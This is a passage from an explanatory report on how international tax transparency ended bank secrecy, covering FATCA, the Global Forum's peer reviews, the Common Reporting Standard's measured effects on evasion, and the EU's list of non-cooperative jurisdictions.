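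But a bank that expects to survive a conviction has less reason to fear another. In 2025 a Credit Suisse company admitted that the bank had kept hiding American money until about 2021. The bank had concealed more than $4 billion in at least 475 accounts, falsified records and broken its 2014 agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Services AG Admits to Conspiring with U.S. Taxpayers* puts the new payment at $510.6 million. The settlement also covered more than $2 billion in undeclared accounts in Singapore, which UBS found and reported after taking over Credit Suisse in 2023.

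### How FATCA works

Prosecutors had to build a case against each bank, but in March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which put pressure on all foreign banks at once.

Under FATCA, a bank searches its records for signs that a client is American, such as a birthplace, address or telephone number in the United States, and asks the client to explain them. If an account belongs to a company that mainly holds investments, the bank has to look for American owners behind it, so UBS's clients could not have avoided being reported by putting a shell company's name on the account. Every year the bank reports its American clients' names, taxpayer numbers, balances and income. It also reports accounts that contain no American securities, so selling those securities would not have helped UBS's clients either.

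If a bank refuses to report its American clients, the payer withholds 30% of the interest, dividends and similar income that the bank receives from the United States, including income on money it holds for clients of other nationalities. Suppose a bank holds $2 billion of American bonds that pay 4%, or $80 million a year. Refusing would cost the bank and its clients $24 million a year. If its secret American clients have $100 million and pay annual fees of 1%, they bring in only $1 million a year. The bank would do better to report them or close their accounts. Many banks closed the accounts of Americans living abroad, including those of honest clients.

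The law depends on banks identifying their clients. Credit Suisse's Singapore branch failed to find out who really owned some of its accounts, and no one noticed for years.

Reporting to the IRS would have broken privacy or secrecy laws in many countries, so foreign banks faced the same conflict as UBS and asked their governments to resolve it. From 2012 the US Treasury offered two kinds of intergovernmental agreement. Under Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, they report directly to the IRS. Banks in a country with an agreement generally avoid the withholding tax if they follow its rules. More than 100 jurisdictions accepted one of the two models.

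Switzerland chose Model 2 in 2013. Its banks reported clients by name if they consented and gave only totals for the rest. The IRS could then request the remaining names as a group. In 2024 Switzerland signed an agreement to switch to Model 1.

### From American data to automatic exchange

FATCA made it harder for havens in the EU to refuse tax cooperation to other member states. Under a 2011 EU directive, a member state that cooperated more widely on tax with a non-member could not deny the same cooperation to another member that asked for it. Luxembourg and Austria, which had defended bank secrecy within the EU for years, now had to either cooperate with Germany as fully as with the United States or expose their banks to the 30% tax.

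In April 2013 Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to exchange FATCA-style data among themselves. Within days Luxembourg announced that it would automatically report interest earned by foreigners from 2015. The OECD then built the CRS largely on the Model 1 agreements, but without the withholding tax.

Switzerland first pursued the anonymous withholding tax it had favoured in 1998, signing agreements with Germany, Britain and Austria. Germany's upper house rejected its agreement in late 2012, partly because past evaders would have stayed anonymous. By 2013 the Swiss banks' association was willing to accept automatic exchange of account information if other financial centres had to do the same.

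In May 2014 Switzerland endorsed the new standard, and a year later it signed an agreement with the EU. In the autumn of 2018 it sent its first data, on about two million accounts.

### What made Switzerland give in

Emmenegger gives most weight to American market power and treats the scandal and the financial crisis as the opportunity to use it. The UBS settlement fits this account well. In February 2009 Switzerland gave up secrecy only for American clients of the threatened bank. Knowledge at Wharton's *Yet More Transparency Comes to Swiss Banking* reports that the Swiss finance minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, later acknowledged that the country "had caved in to outside pressure" from the United States. But American markets had been just as important in 2001, when the OECD's campaign made no progress with Switzerland, so market power cannot explain the timing.

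The financial crisis explains more of the timing. Oberson Abels (2025), a Swiss law firm, says the crisis gave "further impetus" to transparency without being directly linked to bank secrecy. But the link was quite direct for UBS, which the Swiss government had just rescued. Without the crisis, the bank might have risked a longer fight, and the government might have let it.

The threat of a G20 blacklist probably explains the next step better than market power does. When Switzerland accepted exchange of information on request in March 2009, it stopped distinguishing tax fraud from tax evasion for all its treaty partners, not only the United States. Austria and Luxembourg, which faced the same blacklist threat, gave in at the same time, although American prosecutors had not threatened their largest banks.

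Leaks did more to end bank secrecy when a prosecutor could use them against a bank that needed access to the prosecutor's home market, as with Birkenfeld's documents. In February 2008 a former employee's disc of stolen data from LGT, a bank owned by Liechtenstein's royal family, set off investigations in nearly a dozen countries, but Liechtenstein resisted pressure to give up secrecy for another year. Leaks also frightened clients, who could no longer be sure that every bank employee would stay silent.

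EU pressure seems to have mattered most for automatic exchange. The United States already had what it wanted from FATCA and had little reason to care whether Germany also received Swiss data. But European governments had been asking for automatic exchange since the 1990s, and Luxembourg and Austria had blocked it. They might still be blocking it if American law had not forced them to collect the same data for the United States.

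A cloud company in a compute haven might depend on foreign chips or customers the way UBS depended on dollars, but no government has tested this yet.

### Secrecy for Swiss residents

Switzerland kept its secrecy law for domestic clients. Banks do not report a Swiss resident's account to the Swiss tax authorities. Instead, the government takes 35% of the interest on Swiss accounts and refunds it when the owner declares the income. A local tax office that doubts a tax return normally has to ask the taxpayer for bank records rather than the bank, though federal investigators can obtain them in serious cases.

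In 2013 the Swiss government proposed giving tax offices more access to bank data. Opponents collected enough signatures for a national vote on putting financial privacy into the constitution. The government shelved its plan, and the campaigners withdrew their initiative in 2018. Disclosing a bank client's data without authority is still a crime, and since 2015 the law has also covered outsiders, including journalists, who pass on leaked data. German tax offices now receive the balances of their residents' Swiss accounts every year, but Swiss tax offices get no such reports on Swiss residents' domestic accounts.

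## How the Global Forum's peer reviews test tax information exchange

A haven could get off the 2009 grey list by signing 12 tax information treaties, even if it had never answered a request under any of them. The Global Forum's peer reviews check whether members answer these requests. Officials from other countries read each member's laws and ask its treaty partners how it handled their requests.

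### Havens become members

In 2009 the G20 asked for something stronger than the Forum's old series of meetings, and the OECD rebuilt the Forum as a body whose members take part "on an equal footing" (OECD, *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes*, 2025). The Forum now has 173 members and also monitors three non-members it considers relevant, so a haven can't avoid scrutiny by staying out.

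The Global Forum's peer reviews addressed two complaints from 2000, that the OECD tested its own members more leniently and that havens had no say in the rules. Since 2009, Switzerland and Vanuatu have had to meet the same standard, and an official from a haven can help assess an OECD member. Havens had less influence over the content of the standard, which is based mainly on two OECD texts, a model tax information exchange agreement from 2002 and an article in the OECD's model tax treaty. But the Forum's whole membership adopted the stricter version that has applied since 2016.

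### What reviewers look for

Suppose the surgeon from the earlier example holds the $1 million through a company in a haven, and the tax authority at home asks who owns the company and what it earned. The haven can answer only if somebody there kept the records, its tax office has the power to demand them, and a treaty allows it to send them abroad. The Forum's standard has ten elements, grouped under availability of information, access to it, and exchange.

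The elements on availability cover ownership, accounting and bank records. Since 2016, ownership records have had to identify both the shareholder on paper and the "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Invoices and contracts have to back up the accounts. A haven must make sure somebody keeps all these records for at least five years, even if the company no longer exists. Its tax office must be able to get them from anyone in its territory who has them, regardless of secrecy laws.

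### A review from start to finish

A review takes about a year, according to the OECD's *Schedule of Round 2 peer reviews* (2026). Under the OECD's *Methodology for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021), the assessment team usually consists of two officials from other members and one member of the Forum's staff. At least one of them should know the type of legal system under review.

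The Forum first sends a questionnaire to all its members, who have three weeks to reply. Treaty partners report what they asked for, how long the answers took and what went wrong. The jurisdiction under review sees these replies and has six weeks to fill in its own questionnaire on its laws and request statistics. The review normally covers three years of requests.

The team then visits for two to four days. It interviews the tax office and may meet regulators, lawyers' associations and the firms that set up companies. It does not normally see the requests, because tax information is confidential. If a partner complains that it never got a proper answer and the haven disagrees, the team goes back to both until it can establish the facts. It can ask for a copy with the taxpayer's details blacked out, but a haven that can't provide one is not penalised. The team therefore depends heavily on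 treaty partners being willing to complain.

The Forum's staff write a draft in four to six weeks, and the jurisdiction gets up to six weeks to comment. The draft then goes to the Peer Review Group, a committee of 30 members, which discusses it element by element. The group decides by consensus, without a formal vote, and defines consensus to mean that no single jurisdiction can block a report. A member can argue about its own report but takes no part in approving it. The Forum's full membership then has three weeks to object.

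The published report rates each element and gives the jurisdiction one of four overall ratings, which the OECD's *Exchange of information on request ratings* defines roughly as follows.

| Overall rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The jurisdiction applies the standard and has no material deficiencies |
| Largely Compliant | Some deficiencies are material, but they have little effect on exchange |
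| Partially Compliant | At least one deficiency has had, or is likely to have, a significant effect on exchange |
| Non-Compliant | The deficiencies are fundamental |

The Forum treats the top two ratings as satisfactory. Each review report also makes recommendations, and until 2024 the jurisdiction had to report every year on its response to them. A jurisdiction that had improved could ask for a supplementary review, usually after at least a year. Under a system introduced in 2025, the Forum monitors each reviewed jurisdiction every two years. "In-depth reviews" have replaced supplementary reviews, and the Forum can start one itself if a jurisdiction's compliance gets worse.

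### The first round and the G20 list of 2017

In the first round, from 2010 to 2016, the Forum generally reviewed each jurisdiction in two phases. Phase 1 covered its laws, and Phase 2, often a year or more later, covered how it handled requests for information. Countries with long experience of exchanging information went through both phases at once. The Forum assessed 125 jurisdictions and gave 119 of them a final rating.

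Some rich countries did not do well. Austria was only Partially Compliant in 2013, according to the Sovereign Group's *OECD Global Forum upgrades BVI to “Largely Compliant” for information exchange* (2015). Luxembourg, which had refused to endorse the OECD's campaign in 1998, needed a supplementary review to become Largely Compliant, as the consultancy Comsure Group noted.

The Forum had no penalty for a bad rating, so the G20 threatened one. In April 2016 its finance ministers asked for objective criteria for a new list of uncooperative jurisdictions, and the OECD (2016) presented three that July: a satisfactory rating for exchange on request, a commitment to automatic exchange, and participation in the multilateral convention on tax assistance. G20 leaders approved the criteria in September, ordered a list by July 2017 and promised to "consider" defensive measures against listed jurisdictions,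 according to Agence Europe's *International blacklist of tax havens for July 2017*.

A jurisdiction needed to meet only two of the three criteria, according to the tax news site Regfollower. This was lenient, because a Partially Compliant haven could stay off the list by joining the convention and promising automatic exchange. The rule also suited the United States, which had not joined the CRS.

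The Forum then made it even easier to avoid the list by offering jurisdictions a "fast-track" review, in which sufficient progress could earn a provisional rating before the list came out. Fifteen jurisdictions went through it, and only Trinidad and Tobago was still Non-Compliant at the end, according to Tax Journal's *OECD reports strong progress tax transparency standards* (2017). It was also the only jurisdiction on the list published on 28 June 2017. Laffitte and Montagner record that the OECD then stopped publishing the list.

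Oxfam (2017) complained that Bermuda, the Netherlands and Singapore had escaped the blacklist. But Oxfam had taken those names from its own list of the worst *corporate* tax havens, and the G20's criteria were not meant to measure profit shifting. Tax Justice Network's *Empty OECD tax haven blacklist undermines progress* (2017) made a better objection, that the OECD was celebrating progress on exchange on request, which automatic exchange had already superseded.

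The deadline got results, as the 2009 deadline had. Havens joined the convention, changed laws and asked for new reviews. The provisional ratings are harder to defend, because the Forum had little time to see whether the new laws worked. It promised to review the fast-track jurisdictions early in its second round.

### How Seychelles lost and regained its rating

The second round began in 2016 and normally examines law and practice together. During the pandemic the Forum split some reviews into two phases again, and it still does so for members that receive few requests. Seychelles, an Indian Ocean state that had registered about 200,000 offshore companies by 2020, did much worse in this round.

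In 2013 the Forum rated Seychelles Non-Compliant because it did not properly enforce its rules on ownership and accounting records. Some members had also struggled to get it to sign treaties. Seychelles put new obligations on its offshore firms, strengthened supervision and settled the treaty disputes, and by 2015 the Forum rated it Largely Compliant.

The following year journalists published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, and foreign tax authorities sent Seychelles many more requests. According to the OECD's summary of the 2020 review, Seychelles received 162 requests over three years and failed to answer 88% of those for accounting information and 62% of those for beneficial ownership. More than half its companies had been removed from the active register but still existed in law, and their owners could revive them for up to 12 years. The Forum lowered Seychelles' rating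 to Partially Compliant.

The stricter standard explains only part of the fall. The rule on beneficial owners was new, but the requirement for accounting records had applied to Seychelles in the first round too. The 2015 upgrade seems to have relied too heavily on rules that few foreign requests had yet tested.

The EU put Seychelles on its blacklist because of the lower rating. Seychelles passed a series of laws and asked for another review, but in 2023 the Forum raised only three element ratings and left the overall rating unchanged. Seychelles had failed to supply legal ownership information in about 26% of the cases where partners asked for it, and beneficial ownership information in about 35%.

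The government objected strongly. The Seychelles Ministry of Finance's *Seychelles response following Global Forum rating* (2023) blames a single registered agent (a firm that sets up companies and keeps their records) that left the country in 2018 and took its files. The ministry calculated that, excluding that agent's companies, Seychelles would have answered over 99% of requests for legal ownership information and over 91% of those for beneficial ownership information. Seychelles had also closed the gap in 2021 by requiring departing agents to hand over their files. The finance minister, Naadir Hassan, wanted reviews to treat every country fairly, whether "small, big or well-connected".

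Although the ministry was probably right that the same thing would not happen again, the definition of Partially Compliant also covers a deficiency that *has had* a significant effect, and this one plainly had. Knowing which agent had taken the file did not help a foreign tax authority that could not trace a company's owner. Seychelles had also chosen to let private firms hold records that its treaty partners relied on.

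Seychelles then tightened its rules on nominees, people who hold shares for someone else, and allowed its tax office to fine those who withheld information. It also inspected more companies, according to the Seychelles Revenue Commission's *Global Forum Re-Rates Seychelles as Largely Compliant* (2026). The Forum published the new rating of "largely compliant" in January 2026, although Seychelles still needed to answer more requests for accounting information. The EU had already moved Seychelles from its blacklist to its grey list, and on 17 February it took Seychelles off the grey list too. Esparon (2026), in *Seychelles delisted from EU greylist*, calls the new rating the "exact trigger" for that removal.

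The British Virgin Islands had also risen from Non-Compliant to Largely Compliant between 2013 and 2015, but a supplementary review in March 2025 rated them only Partially Compliant (Regfollower, 2025). Two important offshore centres therefore did well at the end of the first round and badly in the second. This supports both the criticism that the early reviews graded legal form and the Forum's reply that later ones test practice.

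### The monitoring results of 2026

In June 2026 the Forum reported on the first 39 jurisdictions to complete its new monitoring. They received more than 18,000 requests in 2023 and 2024 and answered 84% of them within six months, according to the OECD (2026). That is a good result for a system that many havens refused to join in 2000, but roughly 2,900 requests took longer or got no answer.

The total is a poor guide to any one haven's record, because countries that receive many requests account for most of it. A haven that ignored 100 requests would lower the 84% by only about half a percentage point. The 39 jurisdictions also may not be typical, since reports on another 41 in the same cycle are still to come.

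The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) analyses 405 comments from jurisdictions' treaty partners. Of these, 70% expressed satisfaction, 13% raised a matter that needed a response, and 17% came from partners that had a treaty with the jurisdiction but had not used it.

The 39 jurisdictions had 217 recommendations to carry out. By June the Forum considered 32% of them addressed, at least provisionally, and 51% in progress. The jurisdictions had made no real start on 13%, and the Forum had dropped the rest as no longer important enough. Beneficial ownership was still the weak point, with only 25 of its 99 recommendations addressed. Three jurisdictions had regressed.

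The recommendations also show how far the reviews have moved beyond checking laws. The OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026) classes 141 of the 217 recommendations as concerning practice and 76 as concerning law. In 13 cases where a jurisdiction had fixed its law, the Forum replaced the old recommendation with a new one to provide evidence that the law worked. The Forum could have applied the same rule to Seychelles in 2015.

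Some of the changes seem to go beyond paperwork. Antigua and Barbuda dissolved about 13,200 offshore companies in 2024 and 2025 to improve its ownership records, and owners voluntarily closed about 3,500 more, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026). A haven that earns fees from registering companies loses income when they close.

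But the monitoring is weaker than a full review, because it relies on self-assessments and partners' comments, involves no visit and does not normally change a rating. Reviewers also cannot test how a jurisdiction handles requests if it receives none. In January 2026 the Forum found Palau's legal framework "generally in place", although Palau had no network of treaties for exchanging information. The Forum did not give Palau an overall rating, and it will start to examine practice there by 2028. Reviewers of a compute haven would have the same problem if no foreign government had yet asked to inspect a data centre.

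The ratings don't distinguish very well between jurisdictions. By July 2026 the Forum had fully reviewed 135 in the second round and rated 91% of them Compliant or Largely Compliant, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). Havens and their customers mostly need to know which jurisdictions are in the other 9%, and the EU also uses the ratings mainly to identify those jurisdictions.

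Even a haven with the top rating only has to answer the requests it receives. In 2024, members sent requests about at least 32,000 taxpayers, according to the OECD (2025). Members told the Forum that they have used requests more since automatic exchange began, because the bulk data shows them whom to ask about.

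## Automatic exchange of bank account data and its effect on evasion

A tax authority can request account data only about someone it already suspects. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) removes that condition by requiring banks in participating countries to report foreign residents' accounts every year. Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong joined for the 2017 tax year.

Several studies of bank data find that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by about a quarter. A study of Danish tax records finds a much larger effect, with Danes hiding about 70% less wealth than they otherwise would have.

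### One account, from Singapore to France

Suppose a French resident opens an account at a Singapore bank in January 2026 and puts €500,000 into bonds that pay 4% a year. The bank asks for the customer's French tax number and a signed statement of tax residence, which the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) calls a self-certification. The bank must check the statement against its other records, such as a proof of address.

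In 2027 the bank reports the account to Singapore's tax authority, which sends the data to France. Governments usually make these transfers in September. The report lists the customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number, the account balance, and the year's interest, dividends, sale proceeds and other income.

The French authority uses the tax number to find the customer's tax return. France taxes its residents' interest wherever they earn it, and since 1990 it has required them to declare foreign accounts. The return should therefore list the account and €20,000 of interest. If it lists neither, the customer owes the tax, a penalty of 40% to 80% of that tax, and a fine of €1,500 for each year the account was undeclared (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026, *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital*).

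Matching account reports to taxpayers doesn't always work. Reports on older accounts may lack a tax number, so the tax authority has to rely on names, addresses and birth dates. Davoine and colleagues could link 70% of the accounts in the 2021 reports to an individual's tax return, though these held 85% of the money.

### Accounts owned by companies

The French resident could instead open the account in the name of a company in the British Virgin Islands. The bank's duties then depend on what kind of company it is.

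If the company mainly holds investments, the CRS treats it as "passive". As under FATCA, the bank has to find out who controls it and report that person. If less than half of the company's income comes from investments, and less than half of its assets produce such income, it counts as "active" and the bank does not have to look for the owners. The customer chooses the label, and bank staff are supposed to check it, but they may not challenge it because they don't want to lose the customer.

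A company that hires a professional to manage its portfolio may itself count as a financial institution. The bank then leaves the reporting to the company, which the client may control. Leaked records show that one Isle of Man bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*. The duty fell on funds, trust companies and other firms that are usually supervised less than banks.

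In *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) collected data from 16 countries and found that companies and other entities owned 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. About half of that wealth belonged to passive companies. In Denmark and Britain, the reports identified the real owners of only about 60% of the accounts held through such companies.

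### How much data governments exchange

In 2024, governments exchanged data on more than 171 million accounts holding nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025). Parrinello counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025. France received reports on about 1 million accounts from 46 countries for 2016, and on 8 million accounts from 101 countries for 2021.

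The €13 trillion is a poor measure of how much secret money the system has exposed. It includes ordinary accounts, such as one a student kept after a year abroad, and the accounts of trading companies. It also counts some money twice, because banks send a separate report for each owner of a joint account. When Denmark corrected for this, its figure for individuals' wealth in financial centres fell by 41%.

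Boas, Collin and colleagues compared the reports with independent estimates of how much wealth households keep in financial centres. In the five countries with suitable data, the reports covered 70% of the estimated wealth on average. If the British, German and Spanish figures contain as much double counting as Denmark's did, the average falls to 54%. Some of the missing wealth may be in accounts that banks failed to report, but the estimates of total wealth are uncertain.

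Most poor countries receive no bank data, because a country has to collect and send its own before it can receive any. Only about a third of middle-income countries and no low-income countries take part (Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen 2026, *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*).

### The fall in haven deposits

Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), in *Hidden Treasures*, studied deposits that residents of more than 200 jurisdictions held in 39 countries between 1995 and 2018. They wanted to separate evasion from the other effects of tax agreements, which can attract deposits by making investors more certain of their tax bills. So they estimated how deposits in havens and in ordinary countries changed after an agreement, and took the difference. If deposits fell by 20% in havens but rose by 5% elsewhere, for example, they would attribute a fall of about 25% to evaders.

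Research has found that haven deposits fell by about 25% after countries agreed to automatic exchange. Agreements to exchange information on request reduced deposits by 8% to 12%, close to Johannesen and Zucman's 11%, but this result was statistically weak. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) reduced haven deposits by 26%. Other studies find falls of between 12% and 35%.

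None of these results shows that anyone paid more tax. Some of the money may have moved to the United States, which has not joined the CRS. Deposits there from offshore centres rose after it signed FATCA agreements with other governments.

### The Danish study

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) had much better data for *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*. The Danish tax authority let them link the reports it received from foreign banks, about 650,000 a year, to tax returns and records of international transfers. They could therefore see whether people brought hidden money home, declared it but left it abroad, or still failed to declare it.

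Researchers measured how much money Danes brought home from tax havens by comparing transfers from Danes' own haven accounts with transfers from other people's, which were often wages or fees. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. In 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and transfers from people's own accounts then rose by about 150% relative to the others. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1%. The recipients had probably been hiding this money, because their reported wealth in Denmark rose by the full amount while their reported wealth abroad did not fall. By 2019 they had brought home an estimated 13.2 billion kroner (about $2.1 billion).

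The number of Danes who declared foreign interest or dividends rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. It jumped in 2016 among people with accounts in countries that started collecting data that year, and in 2017 among those with accounts in countries that started a year later, so the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) probably caused the increase. Most of the newly declared accounts were small, but they held an estimated 6 billion kroner more than the earlier trend would have predicted.

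The tax authority audited 543 of the 3,655 people whose banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more foreign income than they had declared. From these audits, Boas and colleagues estimate that 78% of the 3,655 really had declared too little. But among the 100 people with the largest gaps, only about 45% had. In the other cases, the bank had often made a mistake or the taxpayer had entered the income in the wrong box.

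| What happened to wealth that Danes would have hidden in 2019 | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They brought it home | 13.2 | 44% |
| They left it abroad but declared it | 6.0 | 20% |
| They did not declare it, but the authority could find it by audit | 3.6 | 12% |
| It remained hidden | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total | 30.1 | 100% |

The first three rows add up to 76%, but most of the wealth in the third was still untaxed. The total falls to 67% if the third row counts only wealth that audits had corrected. The headline figure of 70% is a rounded estimate, and the statistical margins around the three responses give a range of 56% to 95%.

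The total of 30.1 billion kroner is probably the weakest number in the table, because nobody can observe what Danes would have hidden without the CRS. Boas and colleagues estimated how much Danes would have held abroad and subtracted the amount Danes would have declared. They calculated the declared amount from interest and dividends, so it depends on their assumed rate of return. A rate 10% higher lowers the 70% to 63%, and a rate 10% lower raises it to 96%. A separate method, based on international investment statistics, puts the total at 27.2 billion, which is reassuring.

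The table also leaves out accounts that Danes owned through companies, which held nearly half of the household wealth in the reports. Transfers from haven accounts with an owner in another haven, typically a shell company, rose by about 500% relative to the comparison group. This suggests these owners also responded strongly, but the tax returns do not show how much of their remaining wealth they declared.

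Boas and colleagues calculate that the extra tax was at least 7.7 times what the system cost the Danish authority and the banks, even on the extreme assumption that none of the company-owned wealth became compliant.

In France, the number of taxpayers declaring a foreign account rose from under 150,000 in 2012 to nearly 400,000 in 2018. Much of the rise in declared foreign income came from a voluntary disclosure programme that ran from 2013 to 2017. About 45,000 households used it to declare €32 billion, compared with about €7 billion declared under a similar programme in 2009. The French government advertised the later programme as a last chance before automatic exchange began. But France was also then prosecuting people named in a leak from HSBC's Geneva bank, so automatic exchange may not explain the whole increase.

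### Why deposits fell less than evasion

The deposit studies measure how much money leaves a haven. That can be very different from the amount that owners stop hiding, which the Danish study measures.

Suppose a country's residents have $100 million in a haven and have hidden $60 million of it from their tax authority. If the rounded Danish shares apply, they bring home 40% of the hidden money ($24 million) and declare another 20% ($12 million) without moving it, and the authority can see another 10% ($6 million). Hidden wealth falls by 70%, to $18 million, while deposits in the haven fall by 24%.

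The actual Danish figures fit this explanation. The money Danes brought home was equal to 44% of what they would otherwise have hidden, but a little less than 30% of all the wealth they would have held in havens. The second figure is close to the 25% and 26% in the deposit studies.

Timing may explain some of the rest. Danes began moving money in 2013, so a study that compares deposits before and after reporting started will miss some of the response. Deposit statistics also leave out stocks and bonds. But they can overstate the CRS's effect too, because deposits fall even when the owner moves the money to another hiding place.

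### Banks and havens that report badly

If a Singapore bank fails to report a French customer, France loses tax but Singapore does not. France cannot audit the bank, so it has to rely on Singapore to enforce the rules, although Singapore has little to gain from doing so. A government that collected data on foreign users of its data centres would have a similarly weak incentive to enforce reporting.

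Alstadsæter and colleagues used bank transfers to Norway to test whether it matters how strictly a haven enforces the CRS. They focused on accounts that were probably held through a shell company, such as a Swiss account with an owner in the Cayman Islands. After the CRS started, transfers from these accounts rose by up to 73% if the haven enforced it strictly, but the researchers found no response if enforcement was weak.

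That difference is striking, but there is little data from weak enforcers. One measure of enforcement was how much effort a haven made to explain the rules to its banks, and only 211 of the 2,211 observations came from havens that had made little effort. Havens also chose how strictly to enforce the CRS, so the strict ones may differ in other ways. For instance, richer havens tended to make more effort, although dropping them from the analysis did not change the result.

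Boas and colleagues found a way to check the banks themselves. They identified 20,383 people in Denmark who had moved money to or from their own foreign account in both 2019 and 2020. These people must have had an account at the end of 2019, but the Danish authority could link only 48% of them to a report from the right country. Matching problems were partly to blame, since it could link only 68% of all reports to a person. The remaining shortfall suggests that banks sent no report for about 30% of the group:

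$$\frac{68 - 48}{68} \approx 0.30$$

The missing accounts were smaller than average and held about 17% of the group's foreign wealth. Some banks may have had a legal reason not to report them, but others probably broke the rules or had an old address on file.

Havens did about as well on this test as rich non-havens, and poorer non-havens did worst. Banks also did better in countries where they already send data on local customers to help fill in tax returns. Inexperience may therefore explain more of the missing reports than a desire to protect evaders.

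### Tax authorities that don't use the data

South Africa receives reports on more than a million foreign accounts. Around 2016 and 2017, the foreign interest, dividends and similar income that its taxpayers declared doubled from about $200 million to $400 million a year. But foreign banks were reporting about $800 million, so about half of the reported income was still missing from tax returns.

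Johannesen and colleagues used audit records to work out why people risked not declaring foreign income. They compared taxpayers who had declared their foreign income with others who had similar amounts but had not. About 10% of taxpayers received a correction after an audit anyway, and leaving out foreign income raised that chance by only about one percentage point. The tax authority apparently did not systematically compare the foreign account data with tax returns. The risk of a correction was much higher for people with a lot of foreign income, and they were also the ones who began declaring more of it.

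Alstadsæter and colleagues found that haven deposits fell almost twice as much among residents of countries with highly digitised tax authorities as among residents of other countries. Norway's tax authority admitted that it had made only limited use of the data before 2022, partly because the data arrived too late or did not clearly identify the account's owner.

Even in Denmark, taxpayers failed to declare at least 16% of the interest and dividends that foreign banks reported for 2019, compared with less than 1% of the income that Danish employers and banks report. Danish data go straight into a taxpayer's return, but foreign data are harder to use. If a bank in Luxembourg reports a dividend from a Dutch company, for example, the Netherlands may already have taxed it, so a computer cannot simply add the dividend to the Danish tax bill.

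Tax authorities can send letters as a cheap alternative to audits. In 2018 the Danish tax authority wrote to some taxpayers telling them it knew about their foreign accounts. In June, 8% of the recipients corrected their returns for 2016, compared with less than 1% of similar taxpayers who received no letter. The authority did not choose the recipients at random, but corrections rose in the same months it sent the letters.

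### Property, passports and crypto-assets

An evader can also buy assets that banks do not have to report under the CRS, such as real estate. According to Parrinello, about $45 billion, or about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. Twenty-six jurisdictions have since agreed to exchange data on property, but only data they already have "readily available".

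Others buy a passport. Suppose the French resident buys citizenship in another country for perhaps $100,000 and tells the Singapore bank that they live there. If the bank believes this, it will send the report to that country's government instead of France's. After countries introduced schemes to sell citizenship, haven deposits in the names of their residents rose by about 50%.

Crypto-assets were a small market when the OECD wrote the CRS, and the standard left out those that people hold directly. In 2023 the OECD amended it to cover some electronic money, central bank digital currencies, and investments in crypto-assets through funds and derivatives. Banks will also have to report whether the customer has provided a valid self-certification and whether the account has joint owners, which should make double counting easier to correct. In December 2025 Switzerland and South Africa took steps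 to adopt the changes, according to Orbitax's *OECD Tax News*.

The OECD wrote a separate standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, for crypto-assets that people own directly. Crypto exchanges and other service providers will report their users' identities and transactions to the local tax authority, which will pass the data on to the users' home countries. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to the framework. The OECD expects the first data exchanges in 2027, although Parrinello gives 2028. The framework relies on companies that trade or hold crypto-assets for customers, so it will probably miss people who hold their own crypto-assets and deal directly with each other.

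## The EU list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions

The OECD's last blacklist, in June 2017, named only Trinidad and Tobago. The EU published its own that December, naming 17 jurisdictions. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*, the list is for countries outside the EU that have refused to commit to the EU's tax standards or missed the deadline for a commitment they made. Those standards cover profit shifting as well as secrecy, so in principle the list can affect a multinational that holds patents in a haven as well as a person with a hidden account.

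An earlier attempt in 2015 had gone badly. According to Collin (2020), in *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior*, the EU merged its members' national blacklists and named any jurisdiction that appeared on at least ten of them. Each member had its own criteria, so the result looked arbitrary. After protests, the EU insisted that what it had published should not be seen as a list.

### How the EU chose whom to screen

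The EU began its second attempt in September 2016 with a scoreboard that ranked about 160 jurisdictions in three ways, with a cutoff for each ranking.

| Ranking | What it measured | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Economic ties | Trade and investment with the EU, and local affiliates of EU companies | Top 60% |
| Financial activity | Foreign investment and flows of dividends, interest and royalties | Top 40% |
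| Stability | Control of corruption and quality of regulation | Top 70% |

Good governance counted towards selection because a company wants its profits to be somewhere safe. A jurisdiction had to make all three cutoffs. One that ranked in the top 59%, 39% and 69% would qualify, but it would not if the first figure were 61%.

The EU left out its own members. It also left out the countries that the UN classes as least developed, because they would struggle to carry out the reforms. The EU already had transparency agreements with Switzerland and four very small European states, so it did not use the scoreboard to decide whether to screen them. It screened Switzerland anyway and kept it on the grey list until October 2019. The EU used the scoreboard to select 81 jurisdictions.

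In the first half of 2017 the Code of Conduct Group, made up of officials from EU member states, checked the laws of the selected jurisdictions. It then wrote to those that fell short and asked them to promise that they would make reforms by the end of 2018. Jurisdictions that promised went on Annex II, the grey list, which had 47 names at first. Those that made no credible promise went on Annex I, the blacklist. Several soon got off the blacklist by making a promise, and during 2018 the grey list grew to more than 60.

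The Group still monitors the promises, and EU finance ministers make the final decisions in the Council. They have revised the list twice a year since 2020 (Wahl, *List of Non-Cooperative Tax Jurisdictions*). The regular revisions give each promise a deadline, which the OECD's campaign lacked after it postponed its penalties.

### What the EU asks for

The tax transparency criteria, one of three groups, require a jurisdiction to exchange account data automatically, have a Global Forum rating of at least Largely Compliant for exchange on request, and join the multilateral convention on tax assistance.

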